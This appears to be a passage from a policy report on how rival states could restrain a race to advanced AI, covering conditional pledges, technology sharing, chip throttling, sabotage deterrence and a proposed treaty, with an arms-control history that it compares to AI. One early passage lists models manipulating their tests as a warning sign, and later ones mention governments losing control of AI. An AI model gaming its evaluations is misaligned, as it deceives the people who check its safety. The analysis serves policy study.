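A conditional commitment avoids the risk of going first. Suppose two states can each sign a pledge of restraint that takes effect only if both sign. If both do, each gets the payoff from mutual restraint (C). Otherwise both remain free to race, and each gets the payoff from racing (R). Neither can end up racing alone (T) or restraining alone (S) at this stage, so signing is never worse than refusing, even in a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to cheat returns once the pledge takes effect, so enforcing it still requires inspectors and penalties.

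With more parties, the designers must decide how many have to join. In the earlier example of ten contributors to a public good, a pledge that takes effect with four members gives each of them 0.2, while each of the six outsiders enjoys 1.2 for nothing. A pledge that needs all ten gives everyone 2, and nobody can gain by staying out, but a single refusal blocks it. Restraint on a decisive weapon allows less choice. If four states could build it and the pledge binds three, the fourth can leave them all with S. The condition has to name every state capable of a dangerous breakout, which gives each of them a veto. (Some AI companies have made their own safety pledges depend on what competitors do.)

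Rivals can also make commitments that take effect only if certain events occur. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development would slow or stop in response. Her examples of warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in compute use. The two governments would need to agree on which disasters they both wanted to avoid, but they would not have to accept a permanent limit on the pace of AI development or share each other's views on censorship or military AI.

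This design requires restraint when racing is least attractive. In the earlier calculation, racing alone beat mutual restraint at a 5% chance of disaster but not at 15%. A pact that took effect only as the risk rose between those levels would start to bind roughly when T fell below C. But a lead may be worth most at that same moment, when AI is close to improving itself. If the value of a safe win had doubled by then, T would exceed C again.

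Many American officials also doubt that China would keep such a pact. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates the Chinese government's willingness to make and honour robust commitments on AI safety as low. Wagman argues that a pact does not have to rest on trust. She writes that perfect verification is impossible, but that cheating can be made likely enough to be detected, and harmful enough to the cheater, that each side does better to comply.

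### Sharing technology with a laggard

A leader can also reward a laggard for staying out of the race, and sharing knowledge may work better for the leader than paying money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states that accumulate knowledge of AI through research. Each discovery by the leading state may be a transformative breakthrough, which benefits that state and harms the other in every later period. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

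Under the deal they study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older piece of knowledge, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the two race from then on. The deal raises C for both. The laggard gets a stream of tested technology without having to do the research, while the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first and suffers no accidents caused by the laggard.

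Whether both states accept the deal depends on how many discoveries separate them. In Stafford and Trager's worked example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period, and each new discovery by the leader has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it has a good chance of overtaking and prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident of winning and prefers to keep its knowledge to itself. Both prefer the deal only when the gap is two discoveries.

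The gap does not always need to fall in a middle range. When ordinary advances in AI bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without an offer. When accidents are very harmful, the leader may share even with a laggard that cannot win, just to stop it experimenting. The middle range matters when ordinary advances are valuable enough to keep a distant laggard researching, but accidents are not harmful enough for the leader to share just to prevent them. Higher stakes can then help. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard became willing to accept a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share at any gap.

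Sharing knowledge with a laggard can persuade it to stop racing in some cases where paying it would fail. A laggard that takes cash and stops researching falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing just before that point, so the leader plans to stop paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take it and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the bargain. In other cases in the model, however, only cash works.

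The laggard could accept the technology and still carry on researching in secret. Stafford and Trager find that this is sometimes in the laggard's interest, and the leader then refuses to share. But the deal can work without any monitoring of the laggard if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are so likely or harmful that secret research isn't worth the risk.

Stafford and Trager's historical parallel is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. Alliances also account for some of that restraint, and some research finds that civilian assistance makes a state more likely to seek a bomb. Stafford and Trager reply that after India's 1974 nuclear test, suppliers made assistance conditional on joining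 non-proliferation agreements, and that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

The AI bargain requires more of the laggard than the nuclear bargain does. States without nuclear weapons can rely on an ally's for protection, but a state that lets its rival reach a decisive AI breakthrough first would depend on that rival's goodwill afterwards. Technology sharing between great powers would therefore probably need to come with assurances of the kind that Patell and Guest describe.

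### Throttling a rival that will not accept second place

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to pace its AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle that development to get a deal that binds both countries. The supply of advanced chips is the most obvious thing to restrict.

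The threat of throttling works by making the alternative to a deal worse. Suppose a pause that froze the American lead would be worth 1.5 to China, while a mutual race would be worth 2, so China would refuse the pause. If throttling reduced the value of racing by 1, the mutual race would be worth only 1 and China would do better to accept. But if racing alone while the United States paused was worth 4, it would still be worth 3 after throttling, so China would have a strong reason to cheat after signing. To deter cheating, throttling would have to reduce that value by more than 2.5, and the United States would have to detect the cheating first. The threat also doesn't restrain the United States, so China would need leverage of its own.

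China could retaliate against throttling by withholding critical minerals and magnets. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* lists access to them among the immediate problems that Washington has been trying to solve in its trade talks. Throttling could therefore lead to embargoes on both sides before it produced an agreement.

American leverage may also be shrinking. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes China as determined to build its own AI supply chain, a policy that began long before the American controls on chips. It also notes that President Trump seemed to have received nothing from China in return for allowing it to buy American chips. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described two possible directions for American policy, a transactional approach to China or robust enforcement of controls on chips and compute, and called a middle path more likely than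 either. Throttling requires elements of both, since a government has to keep the controls tight enough to hurt and be willing to relax them in exchange for a pause. It also has to make the offer soon if Chinese chips keep improving.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a harsher threat. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids aggressively for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack and survive. The threat needs no treaty. It lowers T, because a lone racer may not get to finish, and raises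 S, because a state that holds back can still prevent its own defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on this threat against terrorists and other rogue actors, and instead want states to keep dangerous AI away from them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* set off a long debate, much of it about whether states could detect what they were supposed to prevent. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists advantages that nuclear deterrence had and sabotage lacks, including clear red lines, good visibility and the ability to tell who attacked. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal admits. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the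 risks of superintelligence, objects that this red line comes very late. Ordinary coding models approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. States could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but until they had them they would not know when to carry out the threat.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers who discover a corrupted model can return to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

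Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND also object that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked. A sabotaged racer ends up with roughly C, the payoff for complying, so it has nothing to lose by trying, and only certain sabotage would deter it. This is Iklé's problem of the cheater who calls tails and breaks even. Deterring the racer with less than certain sabotage requires an extra penalty when an attempt fails. With T at 22 and C at 3, a penalty of 1 deters a breakout only if sabotage succeeds at least 95% of the time, while a penalty of 19 lowers the requirement to 50%. A penalty that large probably means attacking targets other than the AI project. MIRI expects the threat to shift this way, from blocking a project to punishing a country, with a greater danger of war.

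Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states will consider sabotage whatever anyone proposes, because none could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. They think the race itself creates the danger of escalation, which agreed steps and clearer warnings would reduce. They see no need for an exact red line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the grid. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

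These answers deal better with red lines than with the cost of a failed attempt. The expense of protecting a project lowers T, but perhaps not by much when the prize is world dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers deterrence promising, warns that protection could also make the situation dangerously unstable, because if projects become very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. If only one side has both, it can use the threat of sabotage to restrain its rival while remaining free to race.

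### A treaty led by the two leading powers

MIRI proposes drawing the red lines much earlier, around chip production and large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can observe. Its researchers have since drafted a treaty on that basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

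The limits apply to the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, training between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10^22 would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, exceeded it about fourfold. Because better methods keep getting more out of the same number of calculations, the treaty would also ban research aimed at superintelligence, and the coalition could change the thresholds. Members would track chips and check how their owners used them.

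States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which raises C. Outsiders would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions, and if necessary the disruption of their AI projects, all of which lower T. Scher and colleagues extend the halt to outsiders because a narrower pause would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

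Scher and colleagues list many serious drawbacks of the treaty. It would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and opening some paths to authoritarian control. They answer that a race to superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far above the risks societies accept from nuclear power. A government that believed the chance was 1% might well refuse to join. They also concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

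The treaty seems much easier to enforce against a small outsider than against one of the two leaders. If China or the United States broke it, there would be no stronger coalition to enforce it. The other country would have to resume racing, cut off supplies or attack the project, so restraint between the two would depend on the same threats as throttling and MAIM. The treaty would still make those threats more useful by giving the injured side earlier warning and a clear violation to point to.

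### Plan A and the order of steps

A government that wants to slow down AI development must choose whether to regulate its own companies first or reach an international agreement first. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes that countries first coordinate to pace frontier AI and then introduce serious domestic regulation, as part of a broader package of policies. In this order, no country has to restrain its companies before its rivals have agreed to do the same.

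Within weeks, members of the same group were considering the opposite order. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States might do well to start with rules at home and then try to extend them to other countries. Slowing American companies would also partly slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to distil (by training their own models on the outputs) and less advanced methods to steal.

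How much this protects the leader depends on how much the follower copies from it, and in Gan's model the follower copies less as the gap between them closes. Some rules imposed only on the leader also raised total risk in that model, so domestic limits look safer as a short first step than as a lasting substitute for a deal.

### Two powers and a capable outsider

All these proposals are easiest to imagine between two governments. The table describes what happens if a third state that could build dangerous AI within a few years refuses to take part.

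| Proposal | With two powers only | With a capable outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances about how a leader will use AI | Can work if the penalty for breaking them is large enough | The leader can reassure everyone at once, but does not restrain the outsider |
| Conditional pledge | Removes the risk of signing first | Never takes effect, or leaves its members exposed |
| Technology sharing | Can work if the gap is right | Needs a separate bargain, which may fail if the outsider is too close or too far behind |
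| Throttling | Works while the rival depends on foreign supplies | Works if the outsider depends on them too and the suppliers act together |
| Threatened sabotage | Needs visibility and capability on both sides | Needs no consent, but somebody must be able to see and reach the project |
| Treaty led by two powers | Probably lasts a couple of years without wider enforcement | Can survive if both leaders are willing to enforce it |
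| Domestic limits first | Slow a rival that copies | Slow an outsider that copies, but not one with its own methods |

Only the sabotage and treaty proposals include a way to deal with an outsider that cannot be persuaded. Both rely on coercion, which is far riskier against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing from the leaders. Such a state may need reassurance more than punishment, and a treaty that left the United States and China as the only custodians of advanced AI could frighten it as much as a race between them.

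Enforcement against outsiders is even harder for autonomous weapons. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, housed in large buildings, so two great powers acting together could plausibly find and stop most projects. But many states can assemble armed drones from commercial parts, and no pair of governments could cut off or sabotage them all.

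## The record of arms control agreements

States have made agreements to limit weapons for about two centuries. Some parties cheated, some left openly, and some dangerous neighbours never joined. The experience of the states that complied is the best historical evidence of the risk a state takes by limiting its weapons when others do not.

### Which weapons states have agreed to limit

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare" in history and argue that inspections often expose too many secrets. In 2016 the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, mostly without agreed limits. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one from its usual sources. Aircraft were harder to check because a factory that made airliners could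 switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it did not want France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, to find out.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, looked for a pattern across 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five of the technologies changed character over time and count twice, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode they asked how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used the technology. Inspections need to be closer when military and civilian uses look alike, and they expose more secrets when the technology is widely used.

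| Military and civilian uses | Extent of use | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

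The table is better evidence about which weapons states can limit than about how often they limit them. Agreements are exceedingly rare, even though the table shows them in 22 of 29 episodes. An episode counts even if states limited only part of a technology for a few years, and in three of the 16 episodes in the second row, the winners of a war imposed limits on the losers.

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the dead zone. Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Their coding is open to question because they give modern biological and chemical technology the same scores (both have narrow military and wide civilian uses that are hard to tell apart) but put only biological technology in the dead zone. Moving it next to chemical weapons would leave the dead zone with no agreements, so the main pattern would survive. It would also show that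 two similar technologies can have very different treaties, since the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors.

Changes within a single technology are more convincing. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked to inspect Soviet space rockets too, because they used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s its missiles sat in underground silos and its space rockets had grown larger. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers. Vaynman and Volpe say this had little to do with better satellites, while Coe and Vaynman credit them. The changes in Soviet missiles and rockets and the better satellites probably both mattered, since the United States had to see the silos to tell them apart from space launch sites.

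Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, as civilian spacecraft became able to approach and dock with other craft, which meant that a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States could not work out how to prove that the shuttle was harmless without revealing secrets.

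### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They kept their existing weapons but went without new test data. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The scientists left open who would staff the posts, and the governments never built the network.

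The arrangement was loose from the start. The Soviet Union went on testing into the first days of November 1958, after the American halt had begun. President Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. He let the American pledge lapse at the end of 1959 and promised only to give notice before any test. Khrushchev then said the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

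On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began two days later and set off more than 40 bombs in about two months, including the largest in history. The explosions were easy to detect, but the preparations had been secret. At a meeting that November, recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the intelligence official Herbert Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had been arranging the logistics since the spring. Its weapon designers had been working vigorously since 1958.

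The immediate harm was small. On 31 August the White House called the American stockpile "wholly adequate", and within a week President Kennedy ordered underground tests, which began in mid-September. But the United States had dismantled most of its test sites and was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

By then the Soviet Union had learned a good deal. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought it had caught up with the United States in some areas of thermonuclear technology and perhaps moved ahead. Kennedy was more measured in his March 1962 address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). He said the tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union superiority, but that another series might if the West made no further progress.

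Many of the gloomier estimates came from people who wanted to test. Seaborg wrote to Kennedy that Soviet advances could bring "possibly decisive" changes, and the president's adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote "Spell this out" in the margin. Bundy also wrote "Of course it can be done" beside a passage on the difficulty of testing larger bombs underground.

Seaborg had better reason to worry that a test ban would not stop the Soviet Union from spending years preparing for another series of tests. One official suggested that the United States should prepare too, but Seaborg thought this was not feasible. Kennedy later explained that leading scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never take place, and that laboratories could not stay on alert in case another country broke its word. Although both sides had made the same promise, the Soviet Union could more easily stay ready to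 resume testing.

Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty had no inspectors either, but it covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each detect from outside the other's territory. Underground testing remained legal because they could not agree on inspections. The United States first wanted 20 a year, then eight or ten, and Kennedy would have considered five. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". France and China ignored the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, but they were too far behind the superpowers for this to make them leave the treaty.

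### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned its members from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it provided no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

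Outsiders saw very little of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Much better evidence arrived in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. This enormous treaty violation went on for most of two decades and came to light largely because a few insiders talked.

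The states that complied lost little. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war, and the known deaths from them were among its own citizens. It also could not threaten anybody with weapons it claimed not to have. These weapons are slow and depend on the weather, and a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because it did not think it needed them, and its nuclear forces still deterred a Soviet attack.

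It would be a mistake to judge the violation only by what happened, because luck also played a part. If the superpowers had gone to war, a hidden stock of smallpox could have killed millions of people.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections through a draft protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look much the same, and inspectors would have had to visit many laboratories and factories.

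### Missile treaties and their inspectors

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 (INF), the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. American negotiators devised a narrower arrangement, in which inspectors would watch a missile factory with a sensor that could detect a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman add that Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence, which made inspectors seem less dangerous.

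The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 1991. Inspections ended ten years later, as the treaty provided. Vaynman and Volpe see this end date as a way to limit what each side could learn about the other's forces.

The serious violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty came after inspections had ended. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later said Russia had tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal by itself, they said, but together the tests let Russia develop a banned weapon. Russia denied this. Continuing the inspections might not have helped much, since they had covered only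 declared sites.

The United States left the treaty in August 2019, five years after making the accusation. The missile probably did only modest military harm, because Russia could already hit the same targets in Europe from ships and aircraft. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington seldom acts on the violations it finds because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five-year delay and the long uncertainty over Sverdlovsk support this complaint, but the test moratorium does not. Kennedy responded within days because nobody disputed that the Soviet Union had set off a bomb. Governments seem much slower to respond when the evidence is secret and the accused state denies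 the violation.

### A ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. They acted before any army had fielded them widely, though a Chinese company had offered one for sale and the US Army had been developing another. States kept the lasers they valued more, including those that guide bombs, measure distances, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily.

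The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe classify military lasers as easy to distinguish from civilian ones. Widespread use in battle would also leave soldiers with unusual eye injuries. Nobody has established that a party to the ban has used a blinding laser in war. If one did, its enemies would suffer some terrible injuries but would be unlikely to lose a war as a result.

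Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding laser weapons because it came before the weapons had spread. It shows that governments can act early, but they gave up very little because their armies could still shoot enemy soldiers.

### Leaving the mine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, but Russia never did, so its neighbours that joined gave up a weapon that Russia could still use. They accepted this one-sided restraint while a Russian invasion seemed unlikely.

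Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which it laid mines on a huge scale, led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland to reconsider their membership of the Mine Ban Treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the first four countries recommended leaving, saying that the threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland decided to leave soon afterwards. The treaty requires six months' notice, and the three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. Other members dispute its right to do so, because the treaty does not allow a state to complete a withdrawal during a war.

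Countries left the mine ban treaty because the payoffs changed, or at least governments' estimates of them did, and not because anyone cheated. Suppose a country without mines would lose 20 units if an enemy invaded, while a country with mines would lose 1 unit through accidents and damage to its reputation, whether or not war came. The country does better to stay in the treaty as long as it puts the chance of an invasion below 5%. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so neighbours with the same enemy can reach different answers.

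### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries extended it for five years in 2021. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the Biden administration agreed to the extension without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter one tied to talks on weapons the treaty did not cover.

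Inspections under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to restart them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

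Russia had offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months after the treaty expired, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

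In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reports that Putin, Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. American and Soviet leaders made the same statement in 1985, but it does not by itself limit any weapons.

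Either country could now expand its deployed forces fairly quickly by putting stored warheads on missiles that have room for them. In July, a Russian diplomat quoted in the Russian state media report *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) said that Washington was ready to use this spare capacity, although it had not announced an increase in warheads. A build-up would be expensive and make both sides more nervous, but it would be unlikely to leave either one defenceless, because each has enough submarines and mobile or protected missiles to strike back.

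### Why the harm differed

In most of these cases, the complying states had something else to rely on. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 but kept thousands of them, and it kept its nuclear deterrent when it gave up biological weapons. A country can tolerate being cheated on one weapon if its other weapons still protect it. In the payoff table, this keeps S close to R.

Secrecy also made some of the cheating less useful. A government cannot deter or bully anyone with a hidden weapon, and it may have trouble training ordinary units to use it. The main exception is a weapon meant for a surprise attack. But a state that defects openly shows its rivals what they need to respond to. The Soviet tests led to American tests within weeks, and the states leaving the mine ban had to give six months' notice.

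The main danger is a defection that stays secret until it is decisive. Iraq may have come closest to this. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman write that it had come very close to getting nuclear weapons. The war stopped the programme, but it began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, not because inspectors had discovered the programme. A few more years of secrecy could have changed the balance of power in the Middle East.

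### What the record cannot show

The record is hard to generalize from, partly because it contains few cases and most involve the same two superpowers, but mainly because governments choose which agreements to make. They tend to sign when the weapon is not very useful, cheating is easy to see, or the loss from being cheated would be small, so defections from these agreements are likely to do little harm. States have rarely agreed to give up a weapon they considered decisive, so the record does not show that defection from such an agreement would also do little harm.

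Nuclear non-proliferation is the most important partial exception, but many countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally that has them, and five nuclear powers kept theirs under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Historians also know only about the violations that came to light. If they had found violations in 30 of 100 agreements, and each violation had a 60% chance of eventually being discovered, about 50 would actually have been violated. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery. Without Pasechnik's defection and the accident at Sverdlovsk, the Biological Weapons Convention might still look like a case of states keeping an agreement that nobody could verify.

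The record can also understate how well arms control agreements work, because nobody can measure an arms race that an agreement prevented.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" because military and civilian systems differ in their code rather than their appearance, and because AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They place AI in what they call the dead zone, the category for technologies with both of these features.

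Their data supports this less directly than it seems to. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as computer chips and stealth, and they describe AI as a similar enabling technology. They say that including those technologies would have strengthened their results, since states have made no agreements to limit them, but also that states had little to gain from doing so. If uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe, states have a great deal to gain from restraint, and past cases offer little evidence of how hard they would try.

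Whether an AI treaty could be verified depends partly on what it would limit. A ban on all military AI would be hopeless to check. A limit on the largest training projects would involve far fewer sites, making it more like the nuclear case. Data centres are hard to judge from outside, but so are nuclear plants. An American official wrote in 1967 that what went on inside nuclear plants was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". States let inspectors in because a nuclear plant revealed little about the rest of their armed forces, whereas a data centre may reveal much more.

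The table compares the cases on four points that matter to a state deciding whether to hold back. The entries for AI are judgements about a changing technology.

| Case | What outsiders can see | Speed of a breakout | Civilian value of what states give up | Capable parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Most explosions, but few preparations | Months to prepare, years to exploit the results | Almost none | Four |
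| Biological weapons | Very little | Years for a large programme | None for weapons, but great for the science | Dozens |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Fixed sites, and mobile launchers with difficulty | Years | None | The two parties and several outsiders |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres, but little of what runs on them | Perhaps months | Very great | A few |
| Autonomous weapons | The vehicle, but not always the software | A software update, if the vehicles exist | Great for the parts and software | Many |

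The nuclear analogy is weakest on speed and copying. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and which inspectors can weigh. Anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it as quickly as any other file. A new bomb design used to need a test that distant instruments could detect, whereas an AI system can become more dangerous without any such signal.

A secret AI system could also be useful while it remained secret, whereas the Soviet Union gained little from smallpox it could not admit to having. A government with a hidden lead in AI could use it every day to break into computer networks or speed up its weapons research, and its rivals might blame their losses on something else. The limited harm done by past secret programmes is therefore poor reassurance about secret AI programmes.

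Restraint may be easier to sustain in AI than in nuclear weapons in one respect, because a government that considers racing ahead alone may be deterred by the fear of losing control of its AI and causing a disaster that would harm it too. A government that secretly built more nuclear warheads did not expect to lose control of them, so it lacked this fear.

The test moratorium also shows that a pause can leave one side less prepared than the other. American laboratories struggled to stay ready and lost momentum while Soviet designers prepared. AI developers may have less trouble staying ready if a pause lets them keep using their chips and researchers for work on safety and existing models. But the more staff and equipment each side keeps ready, the faster either could break out of the pause.

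The mine ban treaty is a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than any nuclear treaty. Mines are cheap, many countries can make them, and a single non-member with a large army can make its neighbours reconsider their own membership. Lithuania remained in the treaty for more than twenty years while Russia stayed outside it, but decided to leave when it thought it might have to fight Russia.

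## Experiments, surveys and war games

Governments choose which agreements to sign, so researchers cannot easily use historical cases to separate the effect of exposure from other differences between agreements. They can isolate this effect in experiments by giving volunteers, survey respondents or language models the same choice with one detail changed. However, the participants' choices do not put a country at risk.

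### Raising the loss from restraining alone

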